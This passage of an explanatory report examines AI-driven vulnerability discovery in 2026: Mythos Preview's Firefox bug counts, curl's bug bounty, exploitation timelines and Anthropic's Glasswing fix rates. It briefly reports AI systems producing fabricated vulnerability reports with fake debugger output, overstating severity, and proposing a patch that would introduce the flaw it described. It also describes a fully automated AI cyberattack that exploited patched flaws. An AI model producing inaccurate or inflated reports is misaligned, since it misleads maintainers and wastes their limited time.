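Mozilla's breakdown of its 423 April bug fixes is the nearest thing to a comparison of models within one harness. Besides the 271 Mythos Preview bugs fixed in one release, Mozilla's staff found 111 and outsiders reported 41. About a third of the 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models in the same harness, and a third came from fuzzing and other methods. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for roughly 300 of the month's fixes and the other models for fewer than 40. But Mozilla does not say how long it ran each model or at what cost, and it probably used the strongest one most.

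Differences in counting don't explain the gap, because both the 22 and the 271 count individual bugs. The ratio is also about the same for high-severity flaws alone. Mozilla grouped many of its internal discoveries under a few CVE numbers, so three entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, but it has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts are an unreliable measure of security because companies don't have to request CVE numbers for flaws they find themselves.

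Many of these flaws would not be enough alone for an attack. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity based on the kind of crash it causes, without building an attack. Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, a restricted process that limits the damage, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. When Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found, it succeeded in two cases out of several hundred attempts, and only with the sandbox and some other protections removed.

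Whatever made the second batch larger, most of its flaws were probably already in Firefox when the first search ended. The batches were only two releases apart, and the sample of reports that Mozilla published includes a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. The 22 flaws from the first search were therefore far from a complete list.

### How much of the gain came from the model?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting known flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It describes the size of the practical gain in finding flaws as unclear.

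After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic alone, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Epoch AI also cites the company AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence, because someone had already picked out the relevant code.

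Anthropic compares models more directly with an internal benchmark in which each model must find flaws in source code and make the program crash. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one used on Firefox. That is a clear improvement, though far from tenfold. Both results can be right, because a benchmark contains a fixed set of programs, while a model searching Firefox can keep finding flaws for as long as it can reach harder ones.

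Epoch AI's strongest example on the sceptical side is curl, the data-transfer program whose flaw reports we discussed in an earlier section. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws when they received Mythos Preview's results, which were one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found.

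That may be true of Mythos Preview as it was used, but it does not mean that curl had few flaws left. By late November the project had confirmed far more vulnerabilities than its lead developer had expected in April, including a serious one in October. Some were confirmed before the Mythos Preview scan, and some may be in newer code. Still, a nearly clean result from one of the strongest testers then available was a poor guide to what people would find over the next few months.

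A fair comparison would use the same harness, program version and budget for both models. Mozilla could do this with little extra work, since its harness accepts different models.

### Can the defenders find everything?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the April announcement of the 271 fixes, argues that defenders can now win because the number of flaws is finite, Mythos Preview can find every kind of flaw that human experts can, and an expert could have found every flaw it has found so far. If machines can easily find everything that people can, attackers no longer gain from spending months on a single flaw.

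Anderson's example helps to show when this would work. Suppose AI makes both Paddy and Brian $k$ times faster, and Brian fixes everything he finds in a year before Paddy starts. In the following year Paddy can expect to find about

$$k\,e^{-k/100}$$

flaws. Without any speed-up, that is one flaw. If both become 100 times faster, it is 37, because Paddy searches much faster and more than a third of the flaws are still there. If both become 1,000 times faster, it falls to 0.05, because Brian has found almost everything. A shared improvement therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later. In the version with easy and hard flaws, Paddy would still find about three even after the thousandfold speed-up.

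These figures are favorable to Brian because they assume he repairs every flaw immediately and nobody adds new code. Anthropic reported in May that repair was lagging far behind discovery in open-source software.

Firefox so far shows little sign of running out of flaws. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not found all of them, and Braun and Kerschbaumer reported in November that they were still using AI models to find and fix more. That month OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the model had helped to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes all 81 as high severity.

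The method used for the two teams above can't estimate the total from the 271 and the 81. Mozilla had already fixed the 271, so the newer model could not find them again, and some of the 81 may be in code written since April. Running the newer model on a version from before the April fixes would show how many of the 271 it finds independently, as long as it had not learned of the fixes in training.

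The 41 flaws that outsiders reported in April could serve a similar purpose to planted flaws. Mozilla could check how many of them its own harness had also found, which would test the claim that the model can find whatever people can. The test would be less independent if the outsiders had used similar models.

One negative result in Mozilla's records is also more informative than a count. In earlier years, researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox several times by altering *prototypes*, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default in the privileged part of the browser instead of repairing each case separately. Its engineers later saw in the logs of the AI search that the models had tried this route many times and that the change had stopped them. The engineers knew why these attempts had failed, so they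 had good reason to think that other attackers trying the same route would fail too.

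## Do bug bounties find what internal testing misses?

Bug bounties do find flaws that internal testing misses. In the early 2010s they accounted for about a quarter of the security flaws that Google and Mozilla fixed in their browsers. But a low number of valid reports is weak evidence that few flaws remain. Curl's bounty led to only six confirmed vulnerabilities in its last six months, yet the project confirmed 81 from all sources between January and late November 2026.

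### How a bounty works

The owner of a product first publishes rules on what it will pay for and how much. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, almost any security bug in the browser may qualify. The curl project paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Many owners use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which receive reports and handle payments.

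A *hunter*, an outsider who searches for flaws in the hope of a reward, then sends in a private report. The owner's staff have to *triage* it, which means working out whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) describes a label that curl gives reports at this stage and removes once the maintainers have decided. A good report includes a *reproducer*, a script or file that triggers the flaw. For the document importer, that would be an archive with one bad file name. If the hunter doesn't supply a reproducer, the maintainers have to make one, because they also need it to test the fix.

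Usually only the first valid report of a flaw earns the reward. The owner fixes the flaw and publishes an advisory that describes it, lists the affected versions and normally credits the hunter.

### The hunter's calculation

Let $q$ be the chance that a search turns up a valid flaw, $d$ the chance that somebody else has already reported that flaw, $R$ the reward and $c$ the cost of the search. The hunter's expected profit is

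$$q(1-d)R-c.$$

Suppose a bug hunter spends $400 worth of time on a search that has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that pays $2,500. With no competition, the hunter makes $100 per search on average. If 20% of valid finds are duplicates, which pay nothing, the hunter breaks even, and if 75% are, the hunter loses $275 per search.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a search to $20 and changes nothing else. Hunters then break even when 96% of valid finds are duplicates. If they keep joining until that point and submit the result of every search, the owner receives 125 reports for each new flaw, of which 100 are invalid and 24 are duplicates. At the old cost, the owner would receive about six under the same assumptions. The numbers are invented, but they show how cheaper searches can overwhelm a programme even if the tools are as accurate as people.

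When searching for bugs costs little, people are also tempted to submit reports without checking them. Curl's average reward was $1,220 as of late 2024. If one in 200 unchecked reports earned that much, the sender would make about $6 per report on average, which may be more than a few minutes of chatbot use costs. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for half an hour or more, and the sender pays nothing for that time.

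An attacker does a similar calculation, but with the proceeds of an attack instead of the reward, and these can be far larger. Duplicates matter less to the attacker, who can exploit a flaw until users install the fix, even if somebody else found it first.

### What outsiders found, and at what cost

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties:

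| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Each programme cost about as much as one extra developer on the browser's security team. According to Network Computing, the study estimated that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring people to find the same flaws. That estimate compares rewards with salaries and omits the time staff spend on triage, which has since become a much larger expense. A later analysis of HackerOne's data by Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found bounties cost-effective, though Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty services.

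The 28% and 24% are probably higher than the share that staff would have missed, since staff might have found some of those flaws a little later. According to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020), its own fuzzers and crash reports often catch new flaws within days. Mozilla therefore introduced a four-day grace period for new code, and it owes outsiders no reward for flaws its staff find in that time. Bounties for flaws that have been in the code for years are better evidence that outsiders find what staff miss.

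According to Stenberg, successful hunters in curl's bug bounty program ran their own fuzzers on code that curl's fuzzers had tested less thoroughly, looked for patterns that had caused trouble elsewhere, and checked whether earlier fixes had left gaps. Few people did this well. By late 2024 curl had paid 69 rewards to 27 people, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had earned 25. Most recipients in the Chrome and Firefox programs had also received only one reward.

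### Why hunters move on

Hunters find most of what they will find in a programme soon after it opens. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries declined with time $t$ since launch roughly as

$$t^{-0.4}.$$

At that rate, a programme in its 32nd week receives about a quarter as many valid reports as in its first.

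Later finds paid more on average, but not enough to make up for their rarity. The researchers multiplied how often hunters reached a given number of finds by how much they had earned by then. Within a single programme, this measure of expected payoff fell to about a third by the tenth find. Across all programmes together it rose by about half, so a hunter did better by moving around. (They had no data on the cost of searching, and left it out.)

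New programmes drew hunters away from existing ones, as Maillart and colleagues had expected. In the simplest version of the analysis, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. They had also expected the oldest programmes to lose most, but these lost less than younger ones, perhaps because they had fewer hunters left to lose.

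Each hunter seems to have particular skills and soon runs out of flaws that those skills can find. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise programme owners to recruit new hunters rather than try to keep those who have already done well. Programmes with twice as many hunters found slightly more than twice as many flaws, which fits this advice, although software with more flaws may also attract more hunters.

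### Curl with and without a bounty

Curl's bounty worked well for its first five years. By late 2024 the project had received 477 reports, of which about 15% were vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. Most of the bad reports took only minutes to dismiss, but the long, plausible ones took more time, and AI made those easy to produce.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a false vulnerability report about curl from May 2025. The report included a demonstration of the attack and debugger output, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) reports the same problem across bounty programmes, with triage staff spending hours disproving credible-sounding claims.

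During 2025, the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Stenberg estimated that each report took three or more people at least half an hour each, which means at least 30 person-hours of triage per confirmed vulnerability. The maintainers tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and publicly shaming them, but invalid reports kept coming. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the programme would close on 31 January. It had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000.

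In February, Stenberg's first impression was that closing the bounty might not make much difference. In March, after a month of receiving reports through GitHub, curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. The reports then improved sharply. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. These figures mean that curl was confirming vulnerabilities at least six times as fast as in 2025.

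Reports kept coming in. In June curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, six of them found by the security company AISLE. One of the 18 had been in the code for 25 years (Paganini, 2026, *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*), so it was there throughout the bounty. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, and Stenberg announced ten more vulnerabilities on 2 September. The 81 vulnerabilities Stenberg had counted by late November are nearly as many as the bounty produced in almost seven years, although they include flaws from scans the project had asked for.

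Triage is still a burden. Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that the problem is now the number of accurate ones, many about minor flaws. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

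Other projects show a similar improvement in quality. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports of all kinds from 101 open-source projects. AI was involved in 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the valid share rose by almost five percentage points per quarter. But maintainers had not ruled on 62% of the reports in which AI had discovered the bug, so it isn't clear how many of those are valid.

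### Was it the money?

Money does not seem to be the main reason for the flood of reports. Reports to curl doubled after the rewards ended, and an audience member at Stenberg's February talk described a 600% increase at a project that had never had a bounty. Other open-source programmes that did pay, including Ruby's and Rails's, saw no meaningful increase in 2025.

Many bug hunters want recognition. One reporter spent months trying to get a CVE number for a bug that curl's maintainers had fixed but considered too unlikely to matter. MITRE, the organisation that oversees the CVE catalogue, rejected the reporter's appeal in June. Companies that sell AI security tools also gain publicity from finding flaws in well-known software. Before the AI boom, Sridhar and Ng found that higher rewards brought in few extra reports, and they concluded that most hunters were mainly after something other than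 money.

None of this shows that curl's bounty was useless or that closing it improved the reports. AI models improved over the same months, and curl changed platforms twice. Stenberg had expected to lose some skilled professionals when the money stopped. Counting how many of the hunters curl used to pay still send reports would help to settle whether curl lost them.

Payment may matter most for flaws that take experts weeks to find, and we can't learn much about those from the number of flaws that AI finds easily.

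### New rules for hunters

Platforms and owners have mostly responded by making it harder to submit a report. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the changes. Bugcrowd, whose queue of reports had grown by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of the flaw. Immunefi limits new hunters to one report a day until they have earned a reward, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. The Node.js programme on HackerOne excludes newcomers with no record of valid reports. Liu, Lyu and colleagues add that HackerOne and Google have suspended some of their reporting channels.

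HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that programmes can limit invalid AI reports without giving up rewards. They can also change what they pay for. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites changes in Google's rewards and predicts that programmes will increasingly pay for well-validated reports rather than suspicions.

The new rules impose costs on hunters but not on attackers, who don't submit reports. Oyama and colleagues built a model to see whether the owner gains overall. In it, hunters and attackers race to find the same serious flaws, and hunters join only if the expected reward covers the cost of taking part. The owner's costs are

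$$\text{damage from attacks}+\text{rewards}+\beta\times\text{total search effort},$$

where $\beta$ is the triage work that each unit of the hunters' effort creates. In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. If triage costs nothing, the owner's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers win more races. Once triage is expensive enough, the savings outweigh the extra damage.

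The example uses assumed numbers, and a more realistic figure for the attackers' gains can reverse the result. The model also leaves out worthless reports, which the rules are meant to stop, so it probably makes the rules look worse than they are. But it does show how a platform could easily overlook a fall in the total number of flaws found. With fewer rivals, each remaining hunter succeeds more often, so the platform's figures per hunter improve even as the total falls.

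Owners would also notice the lost reports long before they could measure any extra attacks. Oyama and colleagues estimate that an owner would need about 13 reports to detect the drop in the main example, but about 112 breaches to detect the rise in successful attacks.

### What does a quiet bounty prove?

A bounty may receive no valid reports because the product has few flaws, the rewards are too low or hunters haven't noticed it. In 2024 Stenberg thought it was "pretty hard" to find a security problem in curl, and the small number of valid reports in the bounty's final months seemed to support this. In 2026, better tools found many flaws that had been there during the bounty.

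The most useful figure would be the number of hours hunters spent searching. If they spent 10,000 hours and found nothing, the rule of three from the previous section puts the rate of discovery below about three flaws per 10,000 hours. An attacker with similar skills who searched for 1,000 hours could expect to find at most 0.3 flaws. If the hunters spent only 50 hours, that limit rises to 60 flaws. The owner sees no valid reports in either case. Hunters rarely say how long they searched, but a platform could ask them, and those who use AI could report their computing costs.

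Duplicate reports are also useful, because flaws that staff have found but not yet fixed can serve the same purpose as planted ones. If outsiders keep reporting these flaws, capable people are evidently looking, so a lack of new findings is stronger evidence that few flaws remain. Invalid reports, however numerous, show only that the programme has attracted attention.

To find out whether low rewards are the problem, an owner could raise them for a few months without extra publicity. If valid reports increase, that would suggest the rewards were too low. If they don't, the owner would learn little, because Sridhar and Ng's results suggest that hunters respond weakly to money. If reports fall just as a rival programme opens, the hunters have probably gone there.

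When a bug bounty for AI-written software gets no reports, the most likely explanation is usually lack of attention. If a small company offered $500 for flaws in its document importer and heard nothing for a year, probably nobody looked. The company would learn more by paying a tester for a fixed number of hours, because it would know how much searching had been done.

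## After release, are flaws noticed and repaired before attackers use them?

Attackers seem never to use most flaws, but when they do use one, they often start before defenders can respond. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck, which sells data on attacks, recorded the first evidence of exploitation for 495 vulnerabilities, about 1.4 for every 100 CVEs published in that period. In 23% of these cases, the evidence dates from the day the CVE was published or earlier (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

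When defenders find a flaw first, repair is now the slow step. By early November, Anthropic's models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and the company's public record listed only 217 as fixed.

### What monitoring can see

The owner of a released program can watch for signs of attack in several ways. Users' machines send crash reports, and some crashes are failed attacks. Monitoring software looks for odd behaviour, such as a web server suddenly sending large files to an unfamiliar address. Some security companies run *decoys*, computers that do no real work, so anyone who breaks into one is almost certainly an attacker. After a theft or a ransom demand, investigators trace how the attacker got in, and their reports can warn others who run the same software.

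Nearly all of this monitoring detects attacks rather than flaws. If the owner of the document importer relies on it, the first sign of the flaw will probably be an archive that has already written a file outside its folder. Unless the attacker happens to hit a decoy first, the attack may already have done harm by the time the owner learns of the flaw.

Decoys detect only a small part of what attackers do. VulnCheck's decoys, which run real vulnerable software, recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws (12%). In attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, intruders stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had listed neither of the two Langflow flaws in its catalogue of exploited flaws, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first.

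Decoys work best against attackers who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine. A spy who wants one ministry's documents has no reason to touch a decoy, and probably nobody will build a decoy for an importer that only one company uses.

Incident reports are also skewed towards popular software. Seventy-nine organisations were each the first to report exploitation of at least one of the 495 flaws. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, made the most first reports, and a third of the flaws were in tools for managing websites. That may reflect where people look for attacks as well as what attackers prefer to target.

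Defenders occasionally catch an attack in preparation. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found an exploit an attacker planned to use on a large scale, and that finding it may have prevented the attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the importer runs as an online service that receives a million archives a day, ten of them malicious. The monitor flags 99% of the malicious archives and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

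$$\frac{0.99\times10}{0.99\times10+0.001\times999{,}990}\approx0.0098,$$

or about 1%. The monitor raises roughly 1,010 alarms a day. If each takes five minutes to check, the owner needs 84 hours of work a day to find ten attacks.

Catching all ten attacks would hardly improve this figure. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would make about half the alarms real, but that usually means ignoring weaker signs of an attack, so the monitor misses more attacks. If no attack comes for a year, every alarm that year is false, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously before a real one arrives.

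The owner can do better with a narrower rule, such as one that raises an alarm whenever the importer writes outside its own folder. Ordinary archives almost never cause this, so nearly every alarm would be real. Whoever writes the rule doesn't need to know about the flaw in file names, because the rule covers any trick that makes the importer write elsewhere. It would not catch a flaw that does its damage inside the folder.

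### Ten months on average before disclosure

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, measured how long attackers had used flaws before anyone disclosed them (*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, 2013). They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known vulnerabilities, then searched old download records from 11 million computers to see when those files first appeared. If a file appeared before the vulnerability it exploited was disclosed, that was evidence of a zero-day attack.

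They found 18 such vulnerabilities, including 11 that nobody had previously known were attacked before disclosure. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months according to eWeek. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to five orders of magnitude, so the early attackers had probably been selective about their targets.

These figures are historical and cover only 18 cases. The method could find only attacks that used a recognisable file, on a computer in the sample, through a flaw that somebody later disclosed, so it may have missed the longest campaigns. But the study did show that useful evidence can exist for months before anyone knows what to search for. The download records already contained the malicious files, and the researchers could identify them once they knew which flaws to look for.

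### Are attackers getting faster?

Two current measures of attackers' speed appear to conflict. Google's analysts measure the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation, which was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that attacks began before the patch. VulnCheck measures from the publication of the CVE and reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026.

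Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of average. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is −7 days, although nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. The two organisations also measure time from different events and track different sets of flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) interprets the reported mean of −7 days as showing that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists, but the mean alone doesn't establish how often that happens.

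VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which looks like a sign that attackers are speeding up. The full distribution, which combines the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives a less dramatic picture:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
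| 1–31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The share of flaws exploited within the first 31 days barely changed, rising from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were old. One likely reason is that organisations published 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months, which gave attackers more new flaws to exploit. The figures are therefore weak evidence that attackers have become faster at exploiting any given flaw.

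The share exploited by publication day hasn't risen steadily either. It was 23.6% in 2024, so 2025 may just have been a bad year. All these dates record when somebody first found evidence of exploitation, so the attacks may have begun earlier.

Old flaws remain dangerous. Almost a third of the flaws that attackers were first seen using in early 2026 had been public for more than a year.

### From break-in to detection

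Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, uses *dwell time* to mean how long a victim takes to notice an attacker who has got in. Median dwell time across the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. For espionage cases it was 122 days. Exploiting flaws was the most common way in, at 32% of intrusions. Most of the rest began by other means, such as phone calls to staff.

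According to Help Net Security, victims who discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days to do so, while those who learned of it from outsiders took 25. The share who discovered it themselves rose to 52%, from 43% the year before. These figures cover only detected intrusions, so the true typical dwell time is probably longer.

A long delay before an intrusion is detected can also hide the flaw that allowed it. Kutscher describes spies who stayed on network equipment for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. Investigators could see that somebody had broken in but no longer had the records that might explain how. If they can't identify the flaw, nobody can fix it or warn other users of the same equipment. Bilge and Dumitras could look back years using Symantec's old download records, so keeping logs for longer is one of the few measures that help against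 flaws nobody yet knows about.

### What Google and the UK reported in November 2026

On 16 November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the attackers' system continually compares widely used software before and after each patch to infer which flaw the patch fixes, then writes an exploit and launches it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

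Skilled attackers have long studied patches in this way, but an automated system can do it for every patch to many programs at once. A user who waits a week to install an update may now face more attackers.

Google also counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and 8 per month in 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the doubling. But one month is a short period, and the count also rises when investigators search harder.

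Many of the new attacks don't work. After the maintainers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most were broken and probably AI-written. Defenders often treat a published exploit as a reason to patch urgently, but that signal is less useful when so many exploits don't work.

Officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were more cautious, saying at the start of November that the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new and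 that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often without using newly found flaws. The NCSC's examples were a forgotten password-like key and an unprotected connection between programs. Its evidence suggests that most AI-assisted attackers don't yet need unknown flaws. Google's zero-day count suggests that better-equipped attackers use unknown flaws more often than before.

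The NCSC also noted that these AI tools are easy to detect because they try so many things so quickly, but warned that later tools may be harder to detect.

### Counting CVEs that AI-written code caused

None of these figures separates flaws in AI-written code from flaws in human-written code. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar tries to. Its researchers trace published CVEs back to the commits that introduced them, much as the lifetime studies did, and look for signs of an AI tool, such as the co-author line that some coding agents add. They attributed 35 CVEs to AI-written code in March 2026, up from 6 in January, and the project's founder estimated that the true number was five to ten times higher.

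The count is low for several reasons. Some tools leave no mark, particularly those that suggest code as a programmer types, and developers can delete the marks that others leave. Many projects also combine several commits into one before accepting them, which may remove the line that names the AI. The researchers can't see code inside companies, and many flaws never receive a CVE.

The largest gap is probably time. In the study of flaw lifetimes, developers had fixed only a tenth of the security flaws after about six months. Suppose the same is true of AI-written code, half of the fixed flaws get a CVE, and half of those carry a recognisable mark. A count after six months would then include one flaw in 40. (Only the tenth comes from data.)

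Flaws can also be wrongly attributed to AI tools. A co-author line shows that an AI tool took part in a commit, but a person may have written the faulty lines, and tracing a flaw often leads to the wrong commit. The undercount of AI-written flaws is almost certainly much larger than this overcount.

From January to March, developers were using more AI-written code and researchers were finding more flaws of every kind, so the rise over those months isn't evidence that AI-written code was getting worse. To compare AI with people, the radar would also need data on how much code each had written in the same projects.

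News reports sometimes confuse this count with the number of flaws that AI *finds*. Garrity combined two lists and counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI's help by mid-2026, whoever wrote the code. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), close to the overall ratio of 1.4%.

### Project Glasswing, from finding to fix

The best public record of how AI-found flaws move towards repair comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Selected organisations used Claude Mythos Preview on their own software, and Anthropic also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the open-source scan had produced 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Anthropic described what had happened to those serious findings:

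| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Serious findings |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 |
| Valid and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Patched, with a public advisory | 65 |

The rows aren't a perfect sequence. The 530 reports include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked to receive findings directly.

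About 91% of the checked findings were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic used the 62% rate to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws among the 6,202 findings. That projection assumes the unchecked findings are as likely to be serious as the checked ones.

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still well within the 90 days it allows before publishing details, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so repair wasn't especially slow once somebody started. By early June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities, and maintainers had fixed 97 of them.

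The 90 days passed, and the gap grew. In September, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings and their status in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed, so 9% of these were marked fixed. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers who receive many overstated reports may have trouble deciding which to fix first.

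By 2 November the scan had produced 37,966 findings, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had made 7,349 public, withdrawn 419 and marked 217 as fixed. In eight weeks it had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The figure of 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work, and maintainers usually publish a CVE alongside a fix. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings while its ledger listed 202. The ledger gets occasional bulk updates, so some repairs may be missing from it. But even if the true number were 1,000, most of the published findings would still have no known fix.

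### Why one programme has found 38,000 flaws or 129,000

Anthropic gives a much larger figure for the programme as a whole. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes it as saying that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | Verified flaws, mostly in partners' own software, from a survey of some partners |
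| 5,500 | Verified flaws from scans of open-source projects, April to October |
| 37,966 | All findings from those scans by 2 November, most of them unchecked |
| 7,349 | Findings in the public ledger |
| 442 | CVEs that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic |
| 217 | Ledger entries marked as fixed |
| 2 | Of the 442 CVEs, those with evidence of exploitation |

The 217 fixes come to 3% of the public findings. VulnCheck's most striking comparison is 0.6%, which is 217 divided by 37,966, but maintainers never received most of those 37,966 findings and so couldn't have fixed them. Comparing the fixes with the 129,000 flaws would make no sense, because the fixes are in open-source projects and most of those flaws are in the partners' own software.

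Outsiders can't check the 129,000 figure, because a company that finds a flaw in its own service can repair it without telling anyone or requesting a CVE. Anthropic says more than 33,000 of all the verified flaws were serious. It expects the real impact to be at least five times higher, since only some partners answered the survey. That estimate could be too high if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer.

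Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the models and benefits when they appear to find more flaws than anything else. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers actually use, so it benefits when customers conclude that the number of flaws found matters little. Garrity has written that he suspected the launch was a marketing campaign. The two accounts are nonetheless compatible. AI has made finding flaws much easier, and the volunteers who maintain open-source projects can't repair them as fast as AI finds them.

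Owners can fix their own code faster because they don't have to persuade an outside maintainer or wait for one to find the time. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. AI can write patches for outside maintainers too, but The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode on how such patches can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to review them.

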